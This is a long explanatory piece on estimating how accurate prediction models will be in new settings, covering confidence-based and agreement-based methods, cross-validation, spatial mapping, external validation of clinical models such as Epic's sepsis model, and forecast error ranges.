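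Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, uses a model's confidence only to sort cases. Suppose a model gets 80 of 1,000 old cases wrong. The method sets a threshold so that exactly 80 of those cases have lower confidence, say 0.62. If 150 of 1,000 new cases fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 15%. The method assumes that the number of cases below the threshold still equals the number of errors among the new cases, though they need not be the same cases. Garg and colleagues prove that this assumption holds for a simple artificial problem, and show that a small change to the problem makes the method overestimate accuracy.

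### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train the same kind of model twice from different random starting points and count how often the two disagree. The rate of disagreement equals the error rate if the share of models that give an answer matches how often that answer is right. Suppose 80% of models answer "yes" to each of a set of yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is right for 80% of those questions. Two models picked at random disagree with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. One model picked at random is wrong with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8$, which is also 0.32.

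Disagreement between models matches their average error when the share of models giving an answer equals how often that answer is right. This condition fails when models learn the same mistake. If 95% of models say "yes" but "yes" is right only 60% of the time, two models picked at random disagree on 9.5% of cases, while the models are wrong on 41% on average. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that after a shift in the data, agreement can even rise while predictions are consistently wrong. It proposes adding predictions from a large model trained on more varied data.

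Developers often judge language models by agreement, asking one model the same question many times or polling several models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models, putting each question to a model 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less (82% on average, against 89%) and were right slightly more often. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a recorded version and found the same gap in agreement, with the two models equally accurate. Answers with more agreement were still more often right in all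 twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found answers to financial questions that were wrong in the same way across every variant of the question. No check based on agreement alone can detect these errors. Adding models to a panel of judges helps less if the models share mistakes. If the errors of every pair of judges have correlation $\rho$, a panel of $n$ judges is equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two, the figure in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which studies panels of language models.

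*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used agreement to set a model's confidence on mathematics problems in some languages, then tested the method in others. The average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. But one variant that did well without a shift did worse than the token probabilities when the type of mathematics changed.

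### How accurate the estimates have been

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on data with known outcomes, which they withheld from the estimators. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The reweighting in this test defined groups only by the model's confidence.

| Method | New photographs of the same objects (ImageNet) | Product reviews (Amazon) | Satellite images (FMoW) | New kinds of animal in known categories (Living-17) |
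|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 6.5 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 27.0 |
| Average confidence | 6.0 | 2.4 | 12.8 | 26.1 |
| Agreement of two models | 6.2 | 17.9 | 5.7 | 23.5 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence did best on all four, and an error of one or two points is good enough for many purposes. All the methods did much worse in the last column, where the model was tested on kinds of animal absent from its training data. The infants at the clinic present the same problem, and a developer would most want a reliable estimate in such cases.

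The estimates also tend to overstate accuracy, which is the more dangerous error. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) tested several methods on shifts from eleven image datasets. For models trained in the ordinary way, thresholded confidence overestimated accuracy in 70% of shifts, by an average of 8.4 percentage points in those shifts. Average confidence overestimated it in 88% of shifts, by an average of 11.8 points. The overestimates grew as true accuracy fell.

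An estimate of overall accuracy can be good even when estimates for particular classes are poor. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use a model's confidence to estimate its performance. The tests covered 197 shifts in image classification, including photographs of skin lesions from seven other institutions. On average, the existing methods' estimates were off by 6.6 points for overall accuracy and 21.3 points for the F1 score, which combines how many members of a class a model finds with how many of its predictions of that class are correct. Calibrating each class separately reduced these errors to 5.8 and 14.0 points. On a test set containing only the two rarest classes, it reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

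Sometimes a developer only needs to know where a model will do worst, so they can collect outcomes there first. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used a second model to predict a classifier's mistakes, and ranked 15 American cities by how well the classifier would detect offensive tweets. With the language model Gemma-3-12B as the second model, the average rank correlation with the true order was 0.64 for the cities, but about zero for the sentiment of reviews in 15 product categories. With LLaMa-3.1-8B, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.39. Rammouz and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks mainly to the spread of true accuracies, which had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across cities and 1.5 across products. When accuracies are nearly equal, a small error in the estimates can change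 the order, though a wrong order also matters less. A developer without outcomes can't measure the spread, so they don't know how far to trust the ranking.

### An upper bound from disagreement

For a safety decision, an upper limit on the error may be worth more than a best guess. Ben-David and colleagues derived one from a family of possible prediction rules. Let $D$ be the largest change, from old cases to new, in how often any two rules in the family disagree. Let $\lambda$ be the lowest total error, old plus new, that any one rule in the family achieves. For any model $f$ in the family,

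$$R_{\text{new}}(f) \le R_{\text{old}}(f) + D + \lambda$$

Calculating $D$ doesn't require any outcomes, but $\lambda$ depends on the new outcomes, so anyone using the limit has to assume that $\lambda$ is small. Rosenfeld and Garg add that $D$ is hard to compute and that such limits are usually too high to be useful, because they have to hold for every rule in the family at once.

Their own method compares a model with a "critic", a second model trained to agree with the first on old cases and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. Suppose the model's error on old cases is 8%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 3% of old cases and 25% of new ones. The difference, 22 points, is the disagreement discrepancy. The upper bound on the model's error on new cases is $8 + 22 = 30\%$, plus an allowance for sampling. With 5,000 cases of each kind and 99% confidence, the allowance is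 about 5 points. With only 68 new cases, as in their smallest tests, it is at least 18 points.

A model's error is its disagreement with the truth, so the rise in error from old cases to new is exactly its disagreement discrepancy with the truth. Nobody can compute this without outcomes, but if the model's discrepancy with some critic is at least as large, that figure can be used instead without underestimating the rise. Rosenfeld and Garg use only simple (linear) critics, so they assume that the model's discrepancy with the truth is no larger than its largest discrepancy with a linear critic. Every new outcome could still be reversed, but they judge this implausible unless a simple rule could produce it.

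In their experiments, the bound held in 99% of shifts for ordinarily trained models, but it differed from the true error by 15 points on average, compared with 6.7 for thresholded confidence. They also predicted that the bound would fail for models trained to represent old and new cases similarly, because this training leaves few differences for a critic to exploit, whether or not the model is right. For these models, the bound held only 75% of the time.

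### The worst case over a range of shifts

Evaluators can also specify which shifts they consider possible and calculate the highest error among them, an approach called distributionally robust evaluation. One common range includes every population in which no kind of case is more than $1/\alpha$ times as frequent as before. If each prediction is simply right or wrong, the highest error in this range is

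$$\max_Q R_Q(f) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{R_P(f)}{\alpha}\right)$$

because the worst population has as many of the model's mistakes as the range allows. Take a model with a measured error of 2%. If cases can become at most twice as frequent, the worst case is 4%. At ten times it is 20%, and at fifty times it is 100%. The model and the data are the same throughout, so the conclusion depends entirely on the evaluator's choice of $\alpha$. Nor does any value of $\alpha$ cover the infants at the clinic, since multiplying a frequency of zero gives zero.

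A narrower range of possible changes gives a lower limit on the error but needs a stronger justification. For example, an evaluator who allows only the mix of ages to change has to be sure that nothing else will. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers changes in variables that a language model cannot recover from the text. Its bound on performance depends on how strongly these hidden variables are assumed to matter. An evaluator can infer that strength once outcomes from the new population are available, but can then also measure the error directly.

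It can be more informative to start from the highest acceptable error and calculate how much more frequent some cases can become before the error might exceed it. If the model's 2% error must never rise above 10%, the guarantee holds as long as no cases become more than five times as frequent. People who know how the model is used can then discuss whether a larger increase is likely, which is easier than defending a particular $\alpha$.

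### Declining unfamiliar cases

A model can also abstain on the cases where its confidence is lowest and leave them to a person. This reduces coverage, the share of cases the model answers, to lower the error on the cases it does answer. How much the error falls for a given loss of coverage depends on the signal used to choose the cases. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 mini gave wrong majority answers on 42% of GPQA entries when prompted to reason step by step. Keeping only entries with at least 80% agreement retained 59% of them and lowered the error to 28%. For GPT-4.1, the same rule retained 77% of entries and lowered the error only from 52% to 48%.

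Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs seems safer because it addresses new groups, for which most of the estimates above fail. A developer can measure how much an input differs from the old cases and set a cut-off that wrongly flags, say, 5% of familiar inputs. The share of unfamiliar inputs that the cut-off misses depends on what those inputs turn out to be, so it cannot be estimated from old cases. Most flags can also be false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one case in a hundred is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of those, it flags about five familiar cases for every unfamiliar one.

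Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect guide to error. Białek and colleagues cite evidence that changes in inputs often have little effect on a model's performance, so a model that declines unfamiliar cases may decline many it would have got right. Accepting familiar cases that the model gets wrong is a more serious mistake. When the new strain of flu arrives, the patients whom the model misses have no fever. Last month's records contain 820 patients without fever, so a detector that examines each patient's temperature would not flag the missed patients as unfamiliar.

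## How well does testing in some settings predict error in the next one?

A developer who has outcomes from some settings can use them to predict the model's error elsewhere, instead of estimating it from inputs alone. They can hold back some of the cases, or whole hospitals or regions, and test the model on those. The accuracy of the prediction depends on how closely the held-back cases resemble the ones the model will be used on.

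### Cross-validation

Holding back cases is wasteful when there are few of them, because the model can't learn from them. Cross-validation uses every case for both training and testing. With 100 patients, it goes as follows:

1. Shuffle the patients and divide them into ten groups of ten, called folds.
2. Train the model on nine folds, and record its error on each patient in the tenth.
3. Repeat until every fold has been left out once.
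4. Average the 100 errors, then train the final model on all 100 patients.

Each recorded error comes from a model that was not trained on that patient, but the errors come from ten different models, none of which is the final one. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, the average of these errors is closer to the average error of all the models the same procedure would produce from other samples of patients than to the error of the final model. That average is what a researcher needs to compare two procedures, but a hospital wants to know the error of the particular model it is about to use.

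The proof relies on the fact that, when a line is fitted to data with bell-curve noise, how far it is from the true line is statistically independent of how far the data points are from it. The model's true error depends only on the first distance, and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the second. If two hospitals had patients with the same measurements, one might by chance get a good line and the other a bad one, and cross-validation could not be used to tell which hospital had the better line.

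The usual margin of error around the cross-validation estimate is also too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 patients with 1,000 measurements each, only four of which affected the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. They were too narrow because the standard formula treats the errors in different folds as independent, when they are correlated because each patient helps train nine of the ten models. Bates and colleagues correct this by running a second cross-validation inside the first to measure the extra uncertainty.

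### Neighbouring cases

Suppose ecologists have weighed the vegetation on 20 plots of forest in each of ten valleys. Half the variation between plots comes from differences between valleys, and the other half is random variation within valleys. A flexible model can use altitude and rainfall to tell the valleys apart and predict each plot's vegetation weight from the average of the other plots in its valley.

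If the ecologists assign all 200 plots to folds at random, each test plot has neighbours in the training data, and the model's $R^2$ (the share of the variation that its predictions account for) is about 0.47. If they leave out one whole valley at a time, the test plots have no neighbours in the training data, and $R^2$ is about zero, which means the model does about as well as always predicting the overall average. The score from random folds therefore measures how well the model fills gaps in valleys it already has data for.

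Real maps show gaps of this kind. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) reports that when Ploton and colleagues (2020) predicted forest biomass in central Africa, their $R^2$ ranged from 0.14 with test plots kept away from training plots to 0.53 with random folds. For a global map of nematodes, which are tiny soil worms, another team got 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial ones.

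Cases can also be close together in time. Van Calster and colleagues describe models of kidney injury that researchers built from American veterans' records for 2003 and tested on each year up to 2012. The models ranked patients by risk about equally well throughout, but increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If the researchers had mixed all ten years together before splitting the data at random, every test patient would have had contemporaries in the training data, and the drift would have been much harder to see. Splitting by date avoids this because the test patients always come later than the training patients.

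### When splitting by place is too pessimistic

Wadoux and colleagues replied to Ploton's group in 2021 with *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They agreed that random folds overstate accuracy when the plots are clustered. But their simulations showed that spatial folds can greatly understate it when plots are spread evenly over the map. No point on such a map is far from a training plot, so leaving out whole blocks tests the model at distances from the training plots that don't occur when it is used to make the map.

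Both sides can be right in the valley example because the correct $R^2$ depends on which valleys the finished map covers. It is 0.47 for the ten surveyed valleys alone, about zero for ten other valleys, and about 0.2 for all twenty. Neither kind of fold would give 0.2.

Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample instead. The ecologists choose, say, 200 points on the map at random, with every point having a known chance of selection, and measure them. The average error over those points is an unbiased estimate for the whole map, however clustered the training plots were, because the points were chosen at random. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) makes the same point, although CAST's developers also work on cross-validation. The sample estimates the average error for that map at that time, but estimating the error in each valley would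 take enough points in each.

Cost is usually the obstacle, since some of the chosen points may be several days' walk into a rainforest. Most mapmakers instead use large databases of plots that other people measured wherever they happened to work. For them, Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend measuring how far each point on the map is from its nearest training plot, then choosing folds so that test plots lie at similar distances from the plots used for training. If half of the map is more than 50 km from any plot, about half of the test plots should be more than 50 km from the nearest plot used for training.

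Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated Wadoux's simulation of biomass in the Amazon with four layouts, from evenly scattered plots to a map of a new region. Random folds underestimated the error for every layout except the scattered one, while the distances in spatial folds matched those in the prediction task only for the new region. Linnenbrink helped to devise one of the methods for matching these distances, so tests by other groups would be stronger evidence. Matching distances also assumes that the difficulty of prediction depends on distance, but it may also depend on whether a forest 50 km away has the same soil.

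### The area of applicability

A mapmaker can also withhold predictions for places unlike any in the training data. Meyer and Pebesma, in *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020), proposed a way to draw the boundary:

1. Put all the inputs on a common scale, and weight each by how much the model relies on it.
2. For each point on the map, find the distance to the most similar training plot, and divide it by the average distance between training plots. The result is the point's dissimilarity index.
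3. Calculate the same index for each training plot, using only plots in other folds.
4. Take the largest of these values, leaving out outliers, as the cut-off. Points below it form the area of applicability, where the cross-validation error should apply.

The choice of folds changes the boundary of the area where the error estimate applies. In one example, 500 training plots were clustered around 50 locations. With random folds, most plots have a close match from their own cluster in another fold, so the cut-off is low and the area is small. Leaving out whole clusters gives a higher error that applies to a larger area. A mapmaker would be wrong to report the low error from random folds for the larger area, because it applies only to the smaller one.

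The index uses only the model's inputs, so a distant forest with rainfall and temperatures similar to those in the training data would fall inside the area even if its trees were of different species.

### From one hospital to the next

Medical researchers hold back data from whole hospitals for the same reason that ecologists hold back data from valleys. In medicine, an external validation is a test of a finished model in a setting that played no part in building it. Researchers most often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve shows the share of sick patients and the share of healthy patients that a model flags as the alert threshold falls. The AUROC equals the c-statistic from the EuroSCORE example, which is the chance that a sick patient scores higher than a healthy one.

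Suppose three patients with an illness score 8, 5 and 3, and four without it score 6, 4, 2 and 1. There are twelve ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The sick patient scores higher in nine of them, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

The AUROC also depends on how much patients differ from each other. It is easier to rank a healthy 30-year-old and a frail 90-year-old by risk than two frail 90-year-olds. One project tested 104 published models of heart disease on patients from clinical trials, who tend to resemble each other. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64. Adjusting for the narrower mix of patients raised it to 0.68, so Van Calster and colleagues estimate that the mix caused about a third of the fall.

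A model's error can depend on the equipment as much as on the patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78 on a random split. When its developers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the request, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model might be almost useless at a hospital that uses one scanner for everyone.

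Statisticians describe this variation with a random-effects model. Let $\theta_j$ be the true AUROC in hospital $j$, and $\hat\theta_j$ the value that a test there measures, with standard error $s_j$. Then

$$\theta_j \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad \hat\theta_j \sim N(\theta_j, s_j^2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all hospitals and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true values between hospitals. The 95% prediction interval for the true AUROC in the next hospital is

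$$\hat\mu \pm 1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2 + \tau^2}$$

More tests reduce the uncertainty about the average, $\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)$, but they don't reduce $\tau$, so the interval never becomes narrower than $\pm 1.96\tau$. The table shows this for a $\tau$ of 0.055 and tests with a standard error of 0.025 each.

| Hospitals tested | Margin for the average hospital | Margin for the next hospital |
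|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.12 | ±0.16 |
| 5 | ±0.05 | ±0.12 |
| 20 | ±0.03 | ±0.11 |
| 100 | ±0.01 | ±0.11 |

The calculation assumes that the next hospital comes from the same population as the tested ones. If researchers have tested a model only in university hospitals, the interval may be too narrow for a rural clinic.

### How much performance varies

The value of 0.055 is the average $\tau$ that van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024) estimated from 1,603 external validations of 469 models of heart disease and stroke. The standard deviation of $\tau$ between models was 0.015. Their paper, *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction*, appeared in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2025 as *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*. With a $\tau$ of 0.055, a model with an average AUROC of 0.75 could have a true AUROC from 0.64 to 0.86 in the next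 hospital, even after a hundred tests.

Few models have had close to a hundred external validations. The registry that van Leeuwen and colleagues used lists 1,382 models, and 807 of them have none. Of the 469 models in the analysis, 239 had only one, and 69 had five or more. EuroSCORE is an exception, with 83. If an analyst assumes that its true AUROC is the same everywhere, the interval for the next hospital becomes negligibly narrow after about 50 validations, but it stays wide under a random-effects model, which allows the true AUROC to vary between hospitals.

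CRUSADE, a score that estimates the risk of serious bleeding after a certain type of heart attack, shows what can go wrong with a single validation. A year after its publication, a Spanish team measured an AUROC of 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.87. A hospital could easily have expected an AUROC of at least 0.77. Eight more validations followed, and the average over all nine was 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.76, entirely below the first. The estimate of $\tau$ was 0.09, and the prediction interval for the next hospital ran from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 0.89, which is very good.

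The Spanish team's interval correctly described the uncertainty from its limited number of patients, but it left out variation between hospitals ($\tau$), which nobody can estimate from one hospital. Standard software sets $\tau$ to zero when there is only one validation. It often does the same with two or three, because chance alone could explain the differences between them. Van Leeuwen and colleagues checked the resulting intervals by using each model's first few validations to predict the next one. With fewer than five validations, the standard 95% intervals missed the next result far more often than 5% of the time.

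Van Leeuwen and colleagues' remedy is to borrow $\tau$ from the other models. With $\tau$ set at 0.055, CRUSADE's first validation gives a prediction interval from 0.66 to 0.98. An analyst can also borrow the models' average AUROC, about 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.07, because an unusually good first result is probably partly luck. This lowers the estimate for CRUSADE from 0.82 to about 0.78 and gives an interval from 0.64 to 0.92. When they repeated their check with borrowed values, close to 95% of the next results fell inside the intervals, even with a single earlier validation.

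Borrowing a value of $\tau$ from other models works on average over many models. The interval will be too narrow for a model whose AUROC varies unusually widely between places, such as CRUSADE, and too wide for an unusually stable one. The available values come only from models of heart disease and stroke and apply only to the AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues write that calibration usually varies more between places than ranking does. Nobody can borrow a $\tau$ for calibration until someone has estimated it in the same way.

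### The Epic sepsis models

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the threshold studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. It flagged just 183 patients with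 sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

Part of the gap came from a different definition of error. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores produced after a doctor had intervened. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered to patients. The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects changes in both hospital and scoring, and the two sets of figures aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

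Results from other tests also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters in nine hospitals. In that study, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

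Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a stricter clinical definition of sepsis. It is also trained on each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems that had each already tuned it on local data. To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

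| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of all patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Even after local tuning, the second version's AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Each has a margin of error of about 0.01, so that range is too wide to be sampling error. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.046, close to van Leeuwen's average for heart models, though four sites are too few to estimate $\tau$ well. Epic's own tests at three sites had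 given 0.83 to 0.86, and only Oregon's AUROC falls within that range.

The thresholds matter more to a hospital than the AUROC does. If Michigan had adopted Emory's cut-off of 37, its alerts would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, because it needed a cut-off of 14 to reach that figure. The usefulness of an alert also depends on how common sepsis is. If a share $\pi$ of patients have sepsis, and the model flags a share $u$ of those with it and $v$ of those without it, the share of flagged patients who have it (the positive predictive value) is

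$$\frac{u\pi}{u\pi + v(1-\pi)}$$

MetroHealth's model flagged 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 12% in Oregon. But sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so a smaller share of its alerts were correct.

The last row of the table shows patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the model's scores for them, so Wong and colleagues left them out. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

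Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better where more patients arrive with sepsis already developing, and worse in large referral hospitals with sicker patients. Both explanations fit the table, but four sites are too few to distinguish between them. The alerts may also have led doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that define a case of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

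### Sepsis Watch

A model can also keep its performance in a new setting. Duke University built Sepsis Watch, a neural network, from its own patients' records for 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it, without retraining it, on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96, higher than in the original test on held-back Duke patients, even though the new data came from another state, five years later and during a pandemic.

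This is good evidence that a model doesn't have to perform poorly elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of how the model will perform at the next hospital, because all four departments belong to one health system and share management and records, and several of the testers work at the Duke institute that developed the model. The results also can't be compared directly with Epic's, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and Valan's covered only the first 36 hours of each visit.

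The four departments differ more when compared on alerts. In their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan and colleagues set thresholds so that 20% of alerts would be correct at each site. The model then caught 76%, 71% and 61% of cases at three departments but only 27% at the fourth, which had the highest AUROC. The 27% somewhat exaggerates the difference. When they lowered the fourth department's threshold to catch 60% of cases, 16% of alerts were still correct. Accepting a slightly lower share of correct alerts would therefore have closed most of the gap with the other departments, but the department would have needed its own data to discover this.

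*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies of different sepsis models and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. The prediction interval for a new study ran from 0.660 to 0.983, and the AUROC of Epic's first version at Michigan was below that range. The prediction interval reflects differences between models as well as between hospitals, so a hospital can't use it to estimate $\tau$ for a product it is considering. Several of the studies also reused the same public databases, so together they provide less evidence than 34 independent studies would.

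### Is a model ever validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling any model "validated", because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. In another study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as taking hormones ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on which clinician asked. Clinicians differed in how thoroughly they asked and in what they counted as hormone therapy. Better measurement doesn't necessarily help, because a model trained on careless records may do worse when it receives careful ones.

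Testing can't guarantee a model's performance in a new place or a later year, but it can show that performance is likely to vary little. Van Calster and colleagues consider a model that has done well in dozens of varied, recent tests, with little difference between them. They call such a result important and reassuring but not a guarantee, which is true but understates how much the tests would establish. If $\tau$ were 0.01 instead of 0.055, the margin for the next hospital would be about ±0.02, which is narrow enough for most decisions. A prediction interval would make the difference between that model and CRUSADE clear, even if both were called "validated".

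For a hospital, the practical conclusion is to test a model on its own patients before relying on it, correct it if necessary, and keep checking. The commonest correction is recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities without retraining it. If $p$ is the original probability and $p'$ the new one,

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The hospital chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit its own outcomes. Changing $a$ alone raises or lowers every predicted risk. By 2011, EuroSCORE was predicting that 7.6% of patients would die when 2.8% did. Multiplying every patient's predicted odds of death by 0.35 would roughly correct that, and would lower a predicted risk of 20% to 8%. Changing $b$ makes the predictions more or less extreme. The COVID-19 model needed a $b$ of about 0.5 on average, which turns a predicted risk of 90% into 75% and one of 10% into 25% before any change in $a$.

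Recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it does not change the AUROC. It could not have fixed the first version of Epic's model at Michigan, which often ranked patients wrongly. Correcting the ranking requires retraining, which takes much more data because the hospital must estimate far more than the two numbers used in recalibration.

### What small hospitals can afford

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 cases of sepsis in about a year, so it could collect 200 in six or seven weeks. A small hospital with 2,000 encounters a year, 2% of them with sepsis, would have 40 cases annually and need five years to collect 200.

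When data are collected slowly, the thing being measured may change before the test is finished. If a heart surgery unit does 500 operations a year and 2.8% of patients die, it would take about seven years to record 100 deaths. In Great Britain and Ireland, the death rate after heart surgery fell by about a third in ten years, so the unit's early patients would no longer represent its current ones.

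Testing and tuning a model locally take more than data. Valan and colleagues write that tuning requires additional expertise, staff and computing, though they give no figures. They also recommend a silent trial, in which the model runs without alerting anyone while clinicians spend time checking whether it flags the right patients. Wong and colleagues could not run both Epic versions silently because the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. They note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without any local test.

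A small hospital can still estimate how well a model works there by combining its own result with results from elsewhere. Suppose the model averages an AUROC of 0.85 in many other hospitals, with a $\tau$ of 0.055, and the small hospital measures 0.75 from one year's 40 cases. By a standard approximation, that measurement has a margin of ±0.09. Weighting the two figures by their precision gives 0.79, with a margin of ±0.07, so the model probably does worse there than elsewhere. This calculation requires other hospitals to have published their results, including the bad ones.

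Repeated checks are harder to replace. The heart unit with 500 operations a year expects 14 deaths. If the risk rose by half while the model's predictions stayed the same, it would average 21 a year. But even with no change in risk, chance would produce 21 or more deaths about one year in twenty, so the unit might need several years to be sure the model had become inaccurate.

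## What do the errors of past forecasts say about the next forecast?

A hospital can borrow evidence from other hospitals, but someone who forecasts the American economy has no second American economy to test on. They do have a record of earlier forecasts. Retrospective error analysis uses the errors in that record to put a range around the next forecast:

1. Collect past forecasts exactly as the forecasters issued them.
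2. Pair each one with what happened, and subtract.
3. Group the errors by how far ahead the forecast looked, since next year is usually easier to predict than the year after.
4. Calculate the typical size of the errors in each group.
5. Put a range of that size on either side of the new forecast.

For step 4, forecasters often use the root mean squared error. If $f_{t,h}$ is the forecast made in year $t$ for $h$ years ahead, $y_{t+h}$ is the outcome, and there are $n$ such pairs, then

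$$\text{RMSE}_h = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\big(y_{t+h} - f_{t,h}\big)^2}$$

If the errors average zero and follow a bell curve, about 68% of them are no larger than this.

### The Federal Reserve's error ranges

Four times a year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes its officials' projections of growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. Its method for putting error ranges around them comes from Reifschneider and Tulip's *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook from Historical Forecasting Errors* (2007, revised 2017). The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gives the ranges for the June 2026 projections, which are the root mean squared errors of summer forecasts for 2006 to 2025 by various private and government forecasters. The table puts these ranges around the officials' median projections, which come from the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog and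 Reuters' *Fed forecasts see latest hike followed by another before end of year* (2026).

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth (%) | 2.2 ± 1.7 (0.5 to 3.9) | 2.3 ± 1.8 (0.5 to 4.1) | 2.2 ± 2.2 (0.0 to 4.4) |
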